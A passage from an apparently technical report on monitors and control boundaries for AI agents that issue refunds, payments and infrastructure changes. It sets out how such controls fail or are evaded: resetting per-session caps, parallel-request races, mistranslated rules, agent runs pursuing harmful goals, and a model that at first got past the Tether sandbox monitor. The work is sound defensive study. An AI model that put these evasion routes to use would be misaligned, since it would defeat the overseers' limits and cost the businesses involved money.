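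The judge's figure is more informative because it is based on the benchmark's written policy, which the Lean rules cover only in part. The judge was a language model and was sometimes wrong, but an audit of the 88 runs it still flagged with LeanGuard in place also found real gaps. For example, agents handed customers over to human staff too early, which no Lean rule covered. Some confirmations were also wrong. In these tests, another language model stood in for the confirmation screen, so part of the "trusted" evidence came from a model.

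The small drop in completed tasks on τ²-bench could be due to chance. Completion fell more on the shop tasks, from 73.9% to 66.0%, and these are the closest to the refund agent's work.

On DTap, most of the protection came from removing the agents' ability to change anything. Sankar and colleagues let the agents read the customer's records and public data, but gave them no write permissions and no confirmations. The travel agent was hard to misuse because it couldn't book, but it also completed none of its ordinary tasks. In the finance tasks, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 35.6% to zero, but the completion rate for ordinary tasks also fell to zero, from 86.7%.

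Sankar and colleagues traced 1,918 ordinary tasks that agents completed without LeanGuard and failed with it. In 992, LeanGuard refused to register a medical patient, which made later steps fail. In 810, the agent needed to write something but had no authority or approval. Another 103 failed because LeanGuard couldn't model an action's effect or lacked the information to check it. The remaining 13 differed by chance.

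The phone company's tasks rarely need writes. Agents there completed 75.3% of ordinary tasks with LeanGuard and 75.1% without it, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. LeanGuard can therefore protect an agent that only looks things up with almost no effect on how many ordinary tasks it completes. But a refund agent has to send money, and the DTap results don't show how many attacks would succeed if LeanGuard allowed that. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that the read-only setup overstates the protection.

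In the 289 attacks that still succeeded, LeanGuard allowed no tool calls that changed anything. The harm was in what the agent wrote, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis, which a monitor that checks only tool calls can't stop.

A refusal does less harm if the agent can correct the call. Agents had 719 calls blocked when they were told which rule they had broken, compared with 983 when they were told only that the call was refused. Lean can also search for a permitted alternative, or repair, and prove that the policy allows it. For 252 calls that LeanGuard had denied because of a wrong input, the search found 88 repairs, in a median of two milliseconds. Of these, 64 changed a refund's destination to the original payment method. The search ran on recorded calls, so no agent has yet used a repair. The retailer would also have to limit which inputs a repair may change, because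 a repair could satisfy the policy by reducing a refund below what the customer is owed.

### A claim of certain compliance

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) makes a much bigger claim for a similar design, the Lean-Agent Protocol. A compliance officer writes a rule in English, such as a ban on trades above 10% of the firm's available daily capital. Harmonic's AI system, Aristotle, translates the rule into Lean. When an agent proposes a trade, Lean has to prove that the trade satisfies the rule before the order can go out. The paper claims that the protocol gives "cryptographic-level compliance certainty at microsecond latency" and directly satisfies US financial rules, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's Market Access Rule.

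The paper reports no experiment that supports this, and it doesn't measure how often Aristotle translates a financial rule correctly. That measurement is planned for the first phase of the rollout, when the system would run without blocking anything and people would compare its verdicts with those of human reviewers.

The 5-microsecond figure that Rashie cites from AWS comes from another system. According to the Lean project's website, it is the time Cedar's Lean model takes to process one test case. Processing a test case is different from proving that a trade satisfies a capital rule, and the figure doesn't include the time to fetch the firm's current capital.

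The legal conclusion doesn't follow either. As Rashie quotes it, the Market Access Rule requires a broker to maintain controls and supervisory procedures "reasonably designed" to manage its risks. A proof can show that an order is below a stated threshold, but not that the threshold is appropriate, that the capital figure is current or that anybody supervises the system. The quoted wording also doesn't require mathematical certainty, so a firm doesn't need Lean to comply.

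Rashie acknowledges that the translation is the main weakness. If an attacker gets a prohibited action translated as a permitted one, Lean will approve it. Rashie answers that a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, would contain the damage. But an approved order has to leave the sandbox to reach the market, so the sandbox can't contain the damage from a bad trade.

Checking an order against a fixed rule before sending it is a sound part of the design. If the implementation worked as described, a firm could claim that every order it sent satisfied the compiled rule, given the data supplied. That would be useful, but it is much weaker than Rashie's claim that the firm would be "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations".

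### Letting a language model translate the rules

Few compliance officers write Lean or Cedar, so many systems use a language model to turn written rules into code. LeanGuard's developers used one to draft their policies for τ²-bench, then reviewed and corrected the result by hand. The policies came to 45 rules in 583 lines, and the proofs would not have caught mistakes left in them after the review.

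The retailer's rule is that a refund may not exceed the part of the price not yet refunded. Suppose a model translates this as "refund ≤ price". The code compiles, and a solver can prove that no single refund exceeds the price of the order. The proof is valid, but only for the mistranslated rule, so the agent can still refund $80 three times on an $80 order.

Automatic checks catch some other mistakes. In AWS's product, a model drafts the Cedar policy and the validator checks it against a schema made from the tool descriptions. The analysis then looks for rules that allow everything, deny everything or contain impossible conditions. "Refund ≤ price" would pass these checks, but any errors they do find guide a correction. AWS reports that this loop makes the policies significantly more accurate but gives no figure.

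*Beyond Compilation* (2026) measured how often statements translated from ordinary language into Lean compile, and how often they keep their original meaning. Of the translations by the study's own agent, 87.2% compiled, but only 57.7% were faithful to the original according to a model acting as judge. According to human labels, translation errors accounted for 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between the two figures. Feedback from Lean helped the agent more than any other tool, but nearly half of the extra translations that compiled as a result failed the faithfulness check. Newer models seem to do better. For two of them, a review classified only 4 of the judge's 54 rejections as translation errors.

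Accuracy also depends on what counts as correct. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a model fills in a template for each sentence of a written policy, and an ordinary program builds the formal policy from the completed templates. The results matched the reference answer exactly for 30–64% of sentences, but they were faithful to the original for 95.7% of the 714 sentences. Exact matching is too strict because a rule can have several correct translations.

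Even at 95.7% accuracy, a reviewer still has to check the translations. A policy of 45 sentences would have about two wrong translations on average. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 45 are right is 0.957⁴⁵, or about 14%.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translated an 88-rule medical policy into Cedar and replayed recorded agent runs through it. The policy blocked between 94% and 100% of the runs that tried to change a record, including those on ordinary tasks with no attacker. Mondl and colleagues present this as broader coverage than an earlier set of hand-written guardrails, which implemented 23 of the 88 rules. But a policy that denied every write would block 100% of these runs, so a high block rate isn't evidence of accuracy. One of the two rules that fired most often requires confirmation before a write,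 and a recorded agent can't go back and ask for it. The replay therefore doesn't show whether a live agent could do its job under these rules.

A better check is to translate the code back into ordinary language. Palumbo and colleagues number each requirement in the written policy and link every formal rule to one of them, which exposes untranslated requirements. A model then describes each formal rule without seeing the original text, so it can't copy the intended meaning. For the faulty refund rule, it should write something like "a refund may not exceed the price of the order", and comparing this with the written requirement would show that the formal rule omits earlier refunds. If the same model translates in both directions, it may misread the rule in the same way twice.

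Palumbo and colleagues also have a model judge individual decisions from recorded conversations. They revise the policy until it agrees with the model or they conclude that the model was wrong. They point out that this measures whether the policy agrees with the model's reading of the written rules, and that reading may be mistaken.

A rule can also be valid and never apply. Suppose the retailer forbids refunds on orders with the status "chargeback", but its database records them as "charged_back". The rule compiles and causes no errors. If the schema describes the status only as text, a solver treats "chargeback" as a possible value and finds nothing wrong. Checking the rule against real orders it should block would expose the mistake, as would a fixed list of permitted statuses taken from the database.

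The most direct way to measure a translator's accuracy is to compare its policy with one known to be correct. For *AutoCedar* (2026), a program compiled 200 formal specifications into reference Cedar policies, and a language model rewrote each specification as an ordinary business requirement. A tester can give a translator the requirement and use the solver to check whether its policy matches the reference for every possible request. Real policy documents don't come with a reference policy, and they may be vaguer than requirements written from a precise specification.

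The retailer has only four refund rules, so a person can check each one. The most useful cases to check are those near a limit, and the reviewer can judge them without reading Cedar. For example, someone from finance can decide whether the boundary should allow a second request to refund $80 on the same $80 order.

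## Payments, wallets and trading limits

The retailer wants to refund no more than $2,000 in any 24 hours, and even a correct engine can enforce that limit only if it has the true total. Stockbrokers had the same problem before language models existed, because their programs also commit money faster than anyone can watch. Since 2011, US law has required them to put limits between such programs and the market. The first firm that regulators penalised under the rule had set a limit on the account where its unwanted trades piled up, but no software connected that limit to the program sending the orders.

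### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

In 2012 the broker Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. One of its programs, a router named SMARS, received "parent" orders from customers and split them into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. The following account comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

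Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the SMARS servers. Power Peg was designed to send child orders until a counter showed that the market had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on only seven of the eight servers because a technician missed one. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

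On August 1, orders with that flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which didn't stop because its counter no longer worked. SMARS traded more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want in 80 stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

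Knight did have controls, but none of them could stop SMARS:

- Several systems checked orders before they reached SMARS. Nothing compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders that had entered it.
- A price limit applied to some orders, but not to those that Knight received before the market opened for use in the opening auction. All 212 orders were of this kind.
- The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, which no software enforced.
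- A monitoring screen showed positions after the trades had happened. It gave no alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when volumes were high.

The first gap could easily occur around an agent. A check on the refund agent's tool call doesn't help if a bug in the gateway then sends the payment request fifty times. The retailer needs a check that counts requests at the point where they leave for the payment processor.

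Senior staff saw the positions growing but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled", and nobody had acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which then started sending runaway orders too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. A retailer should let its staff cut off the agent's payments before anyone has found the cause.

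Knight had reviewed its controls the year before. Its staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but didn't look for missing ones, as a hazard analysis would have, or consider what a fault in SMARS could do. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when another of its systems mistakenly used test data for real quotes. Knight fixed that system without asking whether the firm could stop erroneous orders in general.

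### The market access rule

The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. It covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers use their connection, as the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker needs controls reasonably designed to do the following:

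- reject orders that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital threshold, added up for each customer and for the broker as a whole
- reject orders outside set limits on price or size, whether singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates
- allow only approved people and accounts to use the trading systems
- give surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades

The broker must also review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. The broker has to reject an order in breach before it reaches the market, so a screen that shows the breach afterwards isn't enough.

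The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer that trades through the broker's connection can't run the financial limits on its own trading. The one exception is that the broker may delegate specific regulatory checks, by written contract, to a customer that is itself a registered broker and has better access to the ultimate customer. The broker may not delegate the financial limits, and it remains responsible for all the controls. Similarly, neither the refund agent nor anyone who writes to it should be able to reset the total that limits the agent.

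The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay $12 million. Knight's chief executive had signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, instead of stating that its controls complied. The SEC treated this as one of the firm's violations, although it accepted that the wording was an unintentional drafting error. Customers should read a vendor's statement about its boundary just as closely.

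### Forty refunds of $499

If the retailer's only rule is the $500 cap on each refund, forty refunds of $499 on different orders would all pass and cost a total of $19,960.

The $2,000 cap over 24 hours stops this attack at the fifth refund. The first four add up to $1,996, and a fifth would raise the total to $2,495. But if the engine keeps a separate history for each session, the total starts at zero in every new session. An attacker can then open ten sessions and get four refunds in each, which costs the retailer $19,960 again.

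Session scope is a limitation of Dogwood, a language AWS released in August 2026 for writing rules about sequences of tool calls. Dogwood extends Cedar, which evaluates each request on its own. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, Dogwood's engine checks a condition about past events against a log, adds the result to the request as an extra field, and then passes the request to Cedar for a decision.

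The log contains three kinds of event. A request event records a call that the engine has authorised, a response event records a call that succeeded, and an error event records a call that was denied or failed. Rules can test whether an event happened within a period, or whether a condition has held since an event. They can also count events or add up the values in one of their fields.

In AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, one sample rule forbids a transfer if the total for the last five minutes would reach 3,000. With transfers of 1,000 each, the engine allows two and denies the third. The sum includes the current request, and the comparison is "at least", so the agent can never reach the threshold exactly. The retailer permits a total of exactly $2,000, so its version needs "more than":

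deny if (sum of refund requests in the last 24 hours, including this one) > 2,000

Another sample uses the count operator to deny a fourth transfer within five minutes. A limit like this would slow an attacker who sends many tiny refunds. The operator counts events without checking who caused them, so a rule that requires two approvals would accept two from the same manager.

AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that these totals include only events with the session ID that the caller chooses and sends with each request. AWS warns that such a limit is "not a security control against a determined caller", because the caller can reset the count by starting a new session. A cap that the caller can reset wouldn't meet the market access rule's standard of exclusive control.

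The count can also reset by accident. When a company adds or changes a temporal policy, AWS ends the active sessions, and any new session starts with an empty history. If the agent has refunded $1,900 by noon and someone then edits an unrelated temporal policy, the agent can refund another $2,000 that afternoon.

The retailer could have its server assign one session ID to all conversations. That would stop customers from resetting the total, but it would weaken rules about the order of events, since a step completed in one customer's conversation might satisfy a rule in another's. It also wouldn't prevent resets after policy changes. A better solution is an ordinary Cedar rule, with the boundary supplying the total from its own database. The retailer could still analyze that rule with Cedar's tools, which don't support temporal conditions, according to InfoQ.

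Dogwood is still useful for rules that apply within a single conversation, such as requiring the agent to look up an account before paying into it. A company that runs Dogwood itself has to supply trusted timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage. AWS intends the open-source reference interpreter for exploring and testing the language, not for authorising actions in production.

### Two requests at the same moment

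A shared total can still produce wrong results if two requests read it at the same time. Suppose the retailer has refunded $1,600 so far, and two requests for $300 arrive together.

| Step | Request A | Request B | Stored total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads $1,600 | | $1,600 |
| 2 | | Reads $1,600 | $1,600 |
| 3 | $1,900 is within the cap: allow | | $1,600 |
| 4 | | $1,900 is within the cap: allow | $1,600 |
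| 5 | Pays $300 and stores $1,900 | | $1,900 |
| 6 | | Pays $300 and stores $1,900 | $1,900 |

The retailer has now paid $2,200, but the database shows $1,900, so the boundary will allow another $100. More simultaneous requests make the error larger. If forty requests for $499 all read a total of zero, all forty pass, and the retailer again loses $19,960. Agents often make several tool calls in parallel, so this can happen without an attacker.

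InfoQ retells an example from AWS in which one word of a Dogwood rule determines whether a $5,000 cap holds. Three transfers of $2,000 arrive before any has finished. A rule that adds up responses finds none and allows all three. A rule that adds up requests reaches totals of $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000, and denies the third transfer. Adding up requests works only if the engine records each request before it decides the next one.

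AWS's sample rule for single-use approvals appears to have the same race condition. It permits a transfer if no transfer has completed since the last approval. If an agent sends two transfers at once after one approval, neither has completed when the engine checks, so both seem to qualify.

The general remedy is an atomic reservation, which checks the limit and adds the new amount in one step that no other request can interrupt. In a database, it can be a single command:

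`UPDATE budget SET used = used + 300 WHERE used + 300 <= 2000`

The database lets only one request at a time change the row. Request A's command raises the total from $1,600 to $1,900. Request B's command then checks whether the new total, $2,200, would be within the $2,000 limit. It wouldn't, so the command changes nothing and the boundary denies the refund. The gateway may send a payment only after a successful reservation. No reservation can raise the total above $2,000, whatever the order or timing of the requests.

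Three details can still break the cap:

- Failed payments. The boundary should release a reservation only if it knows that the payment failed. If the outcome is unknown, it should keep the reservation, as LeanGuard does.
- Retries. A second attempt at the same refund should carry the same reservation number, and the payment processor should refuse to pay twice on one number. Otherwise one reservation could cover two payments.
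- The 24-hour clock. The clock for each amount should start when the payment goes out. Suppose the agent reserves $2,000 at 10:00 on Monday, but the payments are stuck in a queue until 9:30 on Tuesday. If the reservations expired at 10:00 on Tuesday, the agent could then send another $2,000, and $4,000 would leave within about half an hour.

To enforce a limit over a rolling window, the boundary needs a list of dated amounts instead of a single total. It locks the list, adds up the amounts still inside the window, and inserts the new amount before unlocking the list.

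### What a signature covers

Gong (2026) notes in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that a trading signal can be wrong without moving any assets, whereas a payment instruction changes who owns what. Several payment systems for agents therefore require a digital signature from someone with authority. A valid signature shows whose key signed a payment, but not whether the payment is a good one.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, uses signed statements called mandates. If the user is present, the merchant and the user both sign a cart listing its contents and price. If the user is away, they sign an intent in advance, such as "running shoes for at most $120", and the agent shops within those limits. The card network and the bank learn from a further mandate that an agent took part.

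The card networks have their own schemes. Mastercard replaces the card number with a token tied to a particular agent. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature to confirm that Visa recognises the agent.

Cryptocurrency wallets can enforce limits in two ways. In a smart-contract wallet, the account is a program on the blockchain and can reject transfers above a limit. Every computer that validates the chain runs this check, so an agent can't skip it. Transactions on the same contract also run one after another, which prevents the race described above. Alternatively, a signing service can hold the key and sign only what its policy allows. Turnkey's *Time-based policies* gives the example of a user who may sign transactions only during March 2026.

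| Arrangement | Signed content | Who checks it | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2, user present | The exact cart and price | Merchant and payment companies | Whether the user read the cart |
| AP2, user away | The user's conditions | Merchant and payment companies | Whether the purchase is what the user meant |
| Card network credential | The agent's request or payment | Shop, card network or bank | Whether somebody has tricked the agent |
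| Smart-contract wallet | The transfer | The contract | Whether the recipient should get the money |
| Signing service | The transfer, once the policy allows it | The service, before it signs | The same, and any use of another copy of the key |

An agent can spend $119 on the wrong shoes at a fake shop even when the user's signature is valid and the price is within the limit. It might also present the same intent to two shops at once. Each shop sees a valid mandate, so a party that sees both purchases, such as the bank, has to record the first use and refuse the second. A signing service also has to reserve each amount against the limit atomically, because it could otherwise sign two transfers that are each within the limit but together exceed it.

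A signing service's rules can have gaps. Turnkey skips a policy outside its time window. Skipping a permission is safe if no other policy allows the transfer, but skipping a prohibition removes the protection it gave the wallet.

Some payment systems have a built-in cumulative limit. The Machine Payments Protocol, from the payment company Stripe and the blockchain project Tempo, lets an agent open a channel backed by money in escrow and then sign small vouchers as it uses a service. The escrow limits what the agent can spend in that channel. But an agent that can open ten $50 channels can spend $500, just as an agent with ten sessions can use a per-session cap ten times, so the wallet has to limit the total across all channels.

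A standard's name can also mislead a verifier about whether it limits spending. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Ethereum standard ERC-8004 as including spending limits, but Gong treats it as a standard for registries of agents. A registry entry can help identify an agent, but it doesn't cap what the agent can spend. The verifier should look for the program that holds the money and read its limit there.

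#### What proofs and audits cover

The contract in a smart-contract wallet is the easiest of these parts to verify, because it is short and its code is usually public. In 2019 the company Runtime Verification published proofs about an early version of the widely used Gnosis Safe wallet, now called Safe. In February 2025 attackers tampered with the web page that staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit used to approve transfers from a Safe wallet. The staff signed what they believed was a routine transfer. Their signatures were valid, so the contract executed the transaction, which gave the attackers control of the wallet, and Bybit lost about $1.5 billion.

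The Bybit signers were people, but an agent that signs transactions could make the same mistake. A proof that AP2 or a card network checks signatures correctly would not rule it out either. To prevent it, somebody has to compare the signed payment with a trusted record of what the company owes, which for refunds is the orders database.

Verifiers also need to know whether a feature exists outside its documentation. As of early 2026, Mao and colleagues described AP2 as a research proposal with no widely adopted reference implementation. They considered the Machine Payments Protocol, which had a live deployment, the most mature of the agent payment protocols they examined. ERC-8004 was still a draft. A proof about a draft applies to a product only if the product implements that draft without changes, and an audit of a wallet contract applies only to the version the auditors examined. If the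 owner can upgrade the contract, the verifier should also find out who controls the upgrade key, because whoever holds it may be able to remove the limit.

### Payments that nobody can reverse

If a purchasing agent pays by card, the cardholder can dispute the payment with their bank and may get the money back from the merchant. The retailer has no such protection when its refund agent sends money to a customer. It may be able to cancel a refund before it settles, but after that it usually has to ask the customer to return the money.

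Blockchain transfers are even harder to reverse. Once the network has finalised a transfer, only the recipient can return the money, which is how most of the tokens from the Grok-linked wallet came back.

The prospect of recovering money affects how high a cap can be. Let L be the net loss that a company can accept in a day, and r the share of wrongly sent money that it expects to recover. Then:

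cap = L ÷ (1 − r)

With L = $2,000 and r = 75%, the cap can be $8,000. With r = 0, it has to be $2,000. The recovery rate for ordinary mistakes isn't a reliable estimate of the rate for theft, because a thief will move the money quickly. The refund agent deals with strangers, so the retailer should assume r is zero.

Finality also changes when the checks have to happen. A company can review a card purchase the next day and dispute it, but it has to review a final transfer before sending it. Reasonable settings for the three kinds of payment might be:

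| | Card purchase | Card refund | Blockchain transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | May allow for some recovery | Treats all the money as lost | Treats all the money as lost, and caps the wallet's balance |
| Delay | None for ordinary purchases | A short hold if the pattern is unusual | A waiting period for large sums and new recipients |
| Approval | Large or unusual purchases | Refunds above $200 | Large sums and every new recipient |

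A delay helps only if a person or another check can use it to stop the payment. The owner should get a message with a way to cancel, sent through a channel the agent can't write to. Adding a recipient to the approved list should also start the delay. Otherwise an agent could add a thief's address and pay it immediately.

Without a cap, an agent's losses can reach its maximum payment rate multiplied by the time the company takes to notice the problem and stop it. An agent that can send $2,000 an hour could lose $12,000 if the company needs six hours to react. A daily cap of $2,000 would limit that loss to $2,000. Knight lost so much because it had neither an effective limit nor a quick way to stop.

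The simplest way to protect a wallet is to limit its balance. If the agent's wallet contains only one day's budget, a mistake like Lobstar Wilde's can cost no more than that. The key that refills the wallet has to be kept elsewhere, and any automatic refill needs its own cap. If the limit is in dollars but the wallet contains another currency or token, the check also depends on a price. A feed that reports a tenth of the token's actual price would let the agent send ten times the intended value.

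Escrow can make a final transfer partly reversible. Virtuals, a platform for AI agents, has an Agent Commerce Protocol that holds the buyer's money in escrow until an evaluator decides whether the seller has delivered. The evaluator is another agent, and Mao and colleagues point out that compromising it is a new way to attack the system. Escrow also doesn't fit refunds well, because the customer has nothing to deliver except perhaps the returned goods.

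### What financial authorities expect

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities and standard-setters, published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) for consultation on June 10, 2026. It proposed 12 practices, which the FSB's July 7 presentation grouped into four on governance across the organisation and eight on managing AI over its life cycle. According to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, the consultation also covers agents, which it defines as autonomous systems that can plan, reason and carry out complex goals independently.

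Practice 10, on human oversight, acknowledges that people can't continuously monitor agents in practice, as Foveal Risk Advisory noted in its response. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* interprets the consultation as steering banks towards using AI for some of this monitoring. An AI monitor, like any guard model, shouldn't be able to override a fixed limit.

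The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published its final report on responsible AI adoption in October, according to the Bank of Japan's notice *金融安定理事会による最終報告書「AIの責任ある導入に関する健全な実務慣行」の公表について* (2026). DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes the report as a framework to help financial institutions strengthen their governance of AI. The report's most relevant point for agents that make payments is its call for clear, risk-based triggers for human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

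The retailer's $200 threshold is one such trigger. Others could be a new recipient, an irreversible payment, or an unusual number of refunds in an hour. The boundary has to apply these triggers itself. If the agent decides which payments need approval, an attacker who controls the agent can stop it from asking.

The FSB's sound practices aren't binding, and the FSB said in July that it didn't intend them as an international standard. But the law firm Linklaters, in *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, expects that supervisors may over time use them to judge whether firms meet their existing obligations. The market access rule does bind US brokers. Its wording covers orders regardless of what generates them, so a broker that lets a language model place trades still needs pre-trade limits under its own control.

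Foveal Risk Advisory objected that the consultation treated oversight as a bank's internal matter. It asked the FSB to add liability for agents' unauthorised actions as a separate risk, and to address what happens to a consumer's payment rights when an agent starts a payment. A customer whose money has gone to the wrong account may care more about who bears the loss than about how the bank monitors its agents.

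## Changes to production systems and physical plant

A refund request contains most of what a monitor needs to judge it, including the amount, order and recipient. A server command may contain almost none of the information needed to judge it. For example, `./cleanup.sh` could delete temporary files or a customer database, depending on the script's contents, the agent's working folder and the account it is using. The boundary around the cloud operations agent therefore has to determine what an action does before it can apply a rule. For machinery, it may also have to check whether the sensor readings the action is based on are true.

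### Commands that don't show their effects

The command `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*` deletes everything in the folder named in the variable `BUILD_DIR`. If the variable is unset, the shell replaces it with nothing, and the command tries to delete every file on the machine. The command's text is identical in both cases, so a filter that reads only the text has to allow both or refuse both.

Damage to infrastructure also has no common unit. The retailer can add up refunds in dollars and stop at $2,000, but there is no comparable way to total a deleted file, a restarted server and a changed timeout. A cap on the number of changes limits a runaway agent, but the first change could still destroy the database.

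### Running the command in a disposable layer

Tether's disposable layer avoids the need to predict what a command will do. The monitor works in five steps:

1. The command runs in the layer. It can read the real files, but everything it writes stays in the layer.
2. A tracing program records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open a file, start a program or send data. A proxy holds each outgoing network request.
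3. Tether translates this record into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as read, copy, delete and upload.
4. The policy engine checks each action against the security labels on the data involved, and updates the labels as data moves.
5. Tether applies the file changes if the policy allows every action, and otherwise discards them.

A program often can't continue without a reply to a network request, so Tether has to forward or drop each request based on what the command has done so far. If a later step breaks a rule, Tether can discard the files but can't recall a request it has already forwarded.

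The labels explain the earlier example, in which the monitor allows an upload and later denies the same command. Sistla and colleagues use four levels of confidentiality: Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret. Let L(f) be the label of file f, and let T be the highest label of anything the model has read so far. A simple rule then allows the agent to upload f to an outside site only if:

max(T, L(f)) = Public

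The inventory starts as Sensitive, and everything else starts as Public.

| Command | Abstract action | Label of the report before | Decision | Label of the report after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | upload(report, site) | Public | Allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | copy(inventory, report) | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report | upload(report, site) | Sensitive | Deny | Sensitive |

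T stays Public throughout because the copy command doesn't show the inventory to the model. If the agent had displayed the inventory on the screen, T would have risen to Sensitive and the rule would have blocked every later upload, including harmless ones.

Labels also follow data through intermediate copies. If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report, the same rule denies the upload. The agent can still upload a separate status file copied from a public template.

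Dogwood, which works from a log of past events, needs a separate pattern for each possible chain of copying actions. If there are two kinds of copying action, covering chains of up to five copies takes 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 patterns, and none of them detects a chain of six.

Sistla and colleagues proved seven properties of the policy they used in their tests, for sequences of actions of any length. One is that Secret data never reaches the model if the agent starts without any. These proofs are about abstract actions, so they hold on a real machine only if the translation in step 3 misses nothing. To test the translation, they generated flows of data with known labels, carried out each step with a randomly chosen mechanism, and compared the monitor's decision with the correct one. They also had another model try to get past Tether on ten tasks. It succeeded on 40% of them at first and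 on none after two rounds of repairs. Ten tasks are too few to rule out further gaps, but each bypass exposed a specific fault that the developers could fix.

### How Tether compared with a model-based guard

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents doing system administration and software engineering. In some runs the agent did only ordinary work, and in others it also pursued a harmful goal. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, the Claude Code feature in which a language model reviews proposed actions. They ran Auto Mode once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy written into its instructions.

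| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Ordinary runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 4.7% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 9.7% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 3.5% |

Auto Mode missed harmful steps inside scripts, and its verdict on the same run sometimes changed when the check was repeated. It also allowed some requests to sites that the policy excluded, even when its input included the policy.

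The gap was much smaller on the software engineering runs. Auto Mode with the policy caught 143 of 145 harmful runs and wrongly blocked 1.7% of ordinary ones, while Tether caught all 145 and wrongly blocked 5.0%. A company that minds interruptions more than an occasional missed harmful run might reasonably prefer Auto Mode with the policy for this kind of work.

The 100% block rate depends on how Sistla and colleagues chose the runs. They excluded recordings they couldn't replay from start to finish, including those that needed outside services they couldn't imitate. They kept only those remaining runs in which every action happened in the foreground, left a trace and matched one of Tether's abstract actions. The result therefore shows that Tether blocks harm it can observe and represent. Even if future attacks resembled these, the miss rate could still be as high as about 0.9%, by the 3/n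 rule for 344 runs without a miss.

A language model drafted the policy, and the developers revised it after trying it on benchmark runs, so the test doesn't show how well a policy would work on runs that weren't used to write it. The developers set each task's labels and permitted sites from the description of the ordinary work, without using any information about the harmful goals.

No monitor of this type could check many of the excluded runs. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other need somebody to judge content, such as whether an edit to a permitted file sabotages the program. They don't make clear whether these are percentages of all runs or only of those outside the main test. A further 36.3% and 71.5% involved background processes or databases. Tether can intercept these runs by prohibiting background processes and databases, but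 the operations agent's job is mostly restarting services and maintaining databases.

False alarms would also outnumber real ones in practice. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of a company's runs is harmful. In 100,000 runs, Tether would block all 100 harmful ones and, at its 4.7% false-alarm rate, about 4,700 ordinary ones, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Some false alarms would still be worth reviewing. Of the 74 in the test, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected files and 7 from contact with undeclared sites. The other 17 came from commands such as a text search over the whole disk, which opens secret files too.

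Databases have a form of staging that could fill part of the gap. The boundary can run a change inside a transaction, count the rows it affects, and then commit or undo the change. A rule might refuse any change that deletes more than 100 customer records, however the agent wrote the query.

Requests to a cloud provider remain a problem because Tether's actions record where a request goes and which files fed into it, but not the operation requested. A deletion like the one at PocketOS reaches the provider as a web request, so a policy that lets the agent contact the provider at all can't allow it to list storage volumes while blocking it from deleting one. Distinguishing the two requires a check that uses a description of the change itself.

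### Checking an infrastructure plan

Many companies describe their cloud systems in text files and use a tool such as Terraform to create the matching servers and databases. Engineers call this infrastructure as code. Terraform first compares the files with its record of what exists and computes a plan, which lists every object it will create, change or delete. It then applies the plan.

The boundary should check the Terraform plan, because the text of the configuration files can be as misleading as a shell command. *A Terraform Rename Shouldn't Delete Your Database* (Smith, 2026) describes a scenario in which an AI coding agent tidies up the names in these files. The edit looks cosmetic, and a busy reviewer approves it. But one of the renamed resources is the production database, which the plan will destroy.

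Suppose the operations agent renames the database `orders` to `orders_db` in the Terraform files. Terraform identifies an object by its type and its name in those files, so it treats `orders_db` as a new database. It plans to delete `orders`, which the files no longer describe, and create `orders_db`, which will be empty.

| Edit | What a reviewer of the files reads | What the plan contains |
|---|---|---|
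| Rename only | One changed word | Delete `orders`; create `orders_db` |
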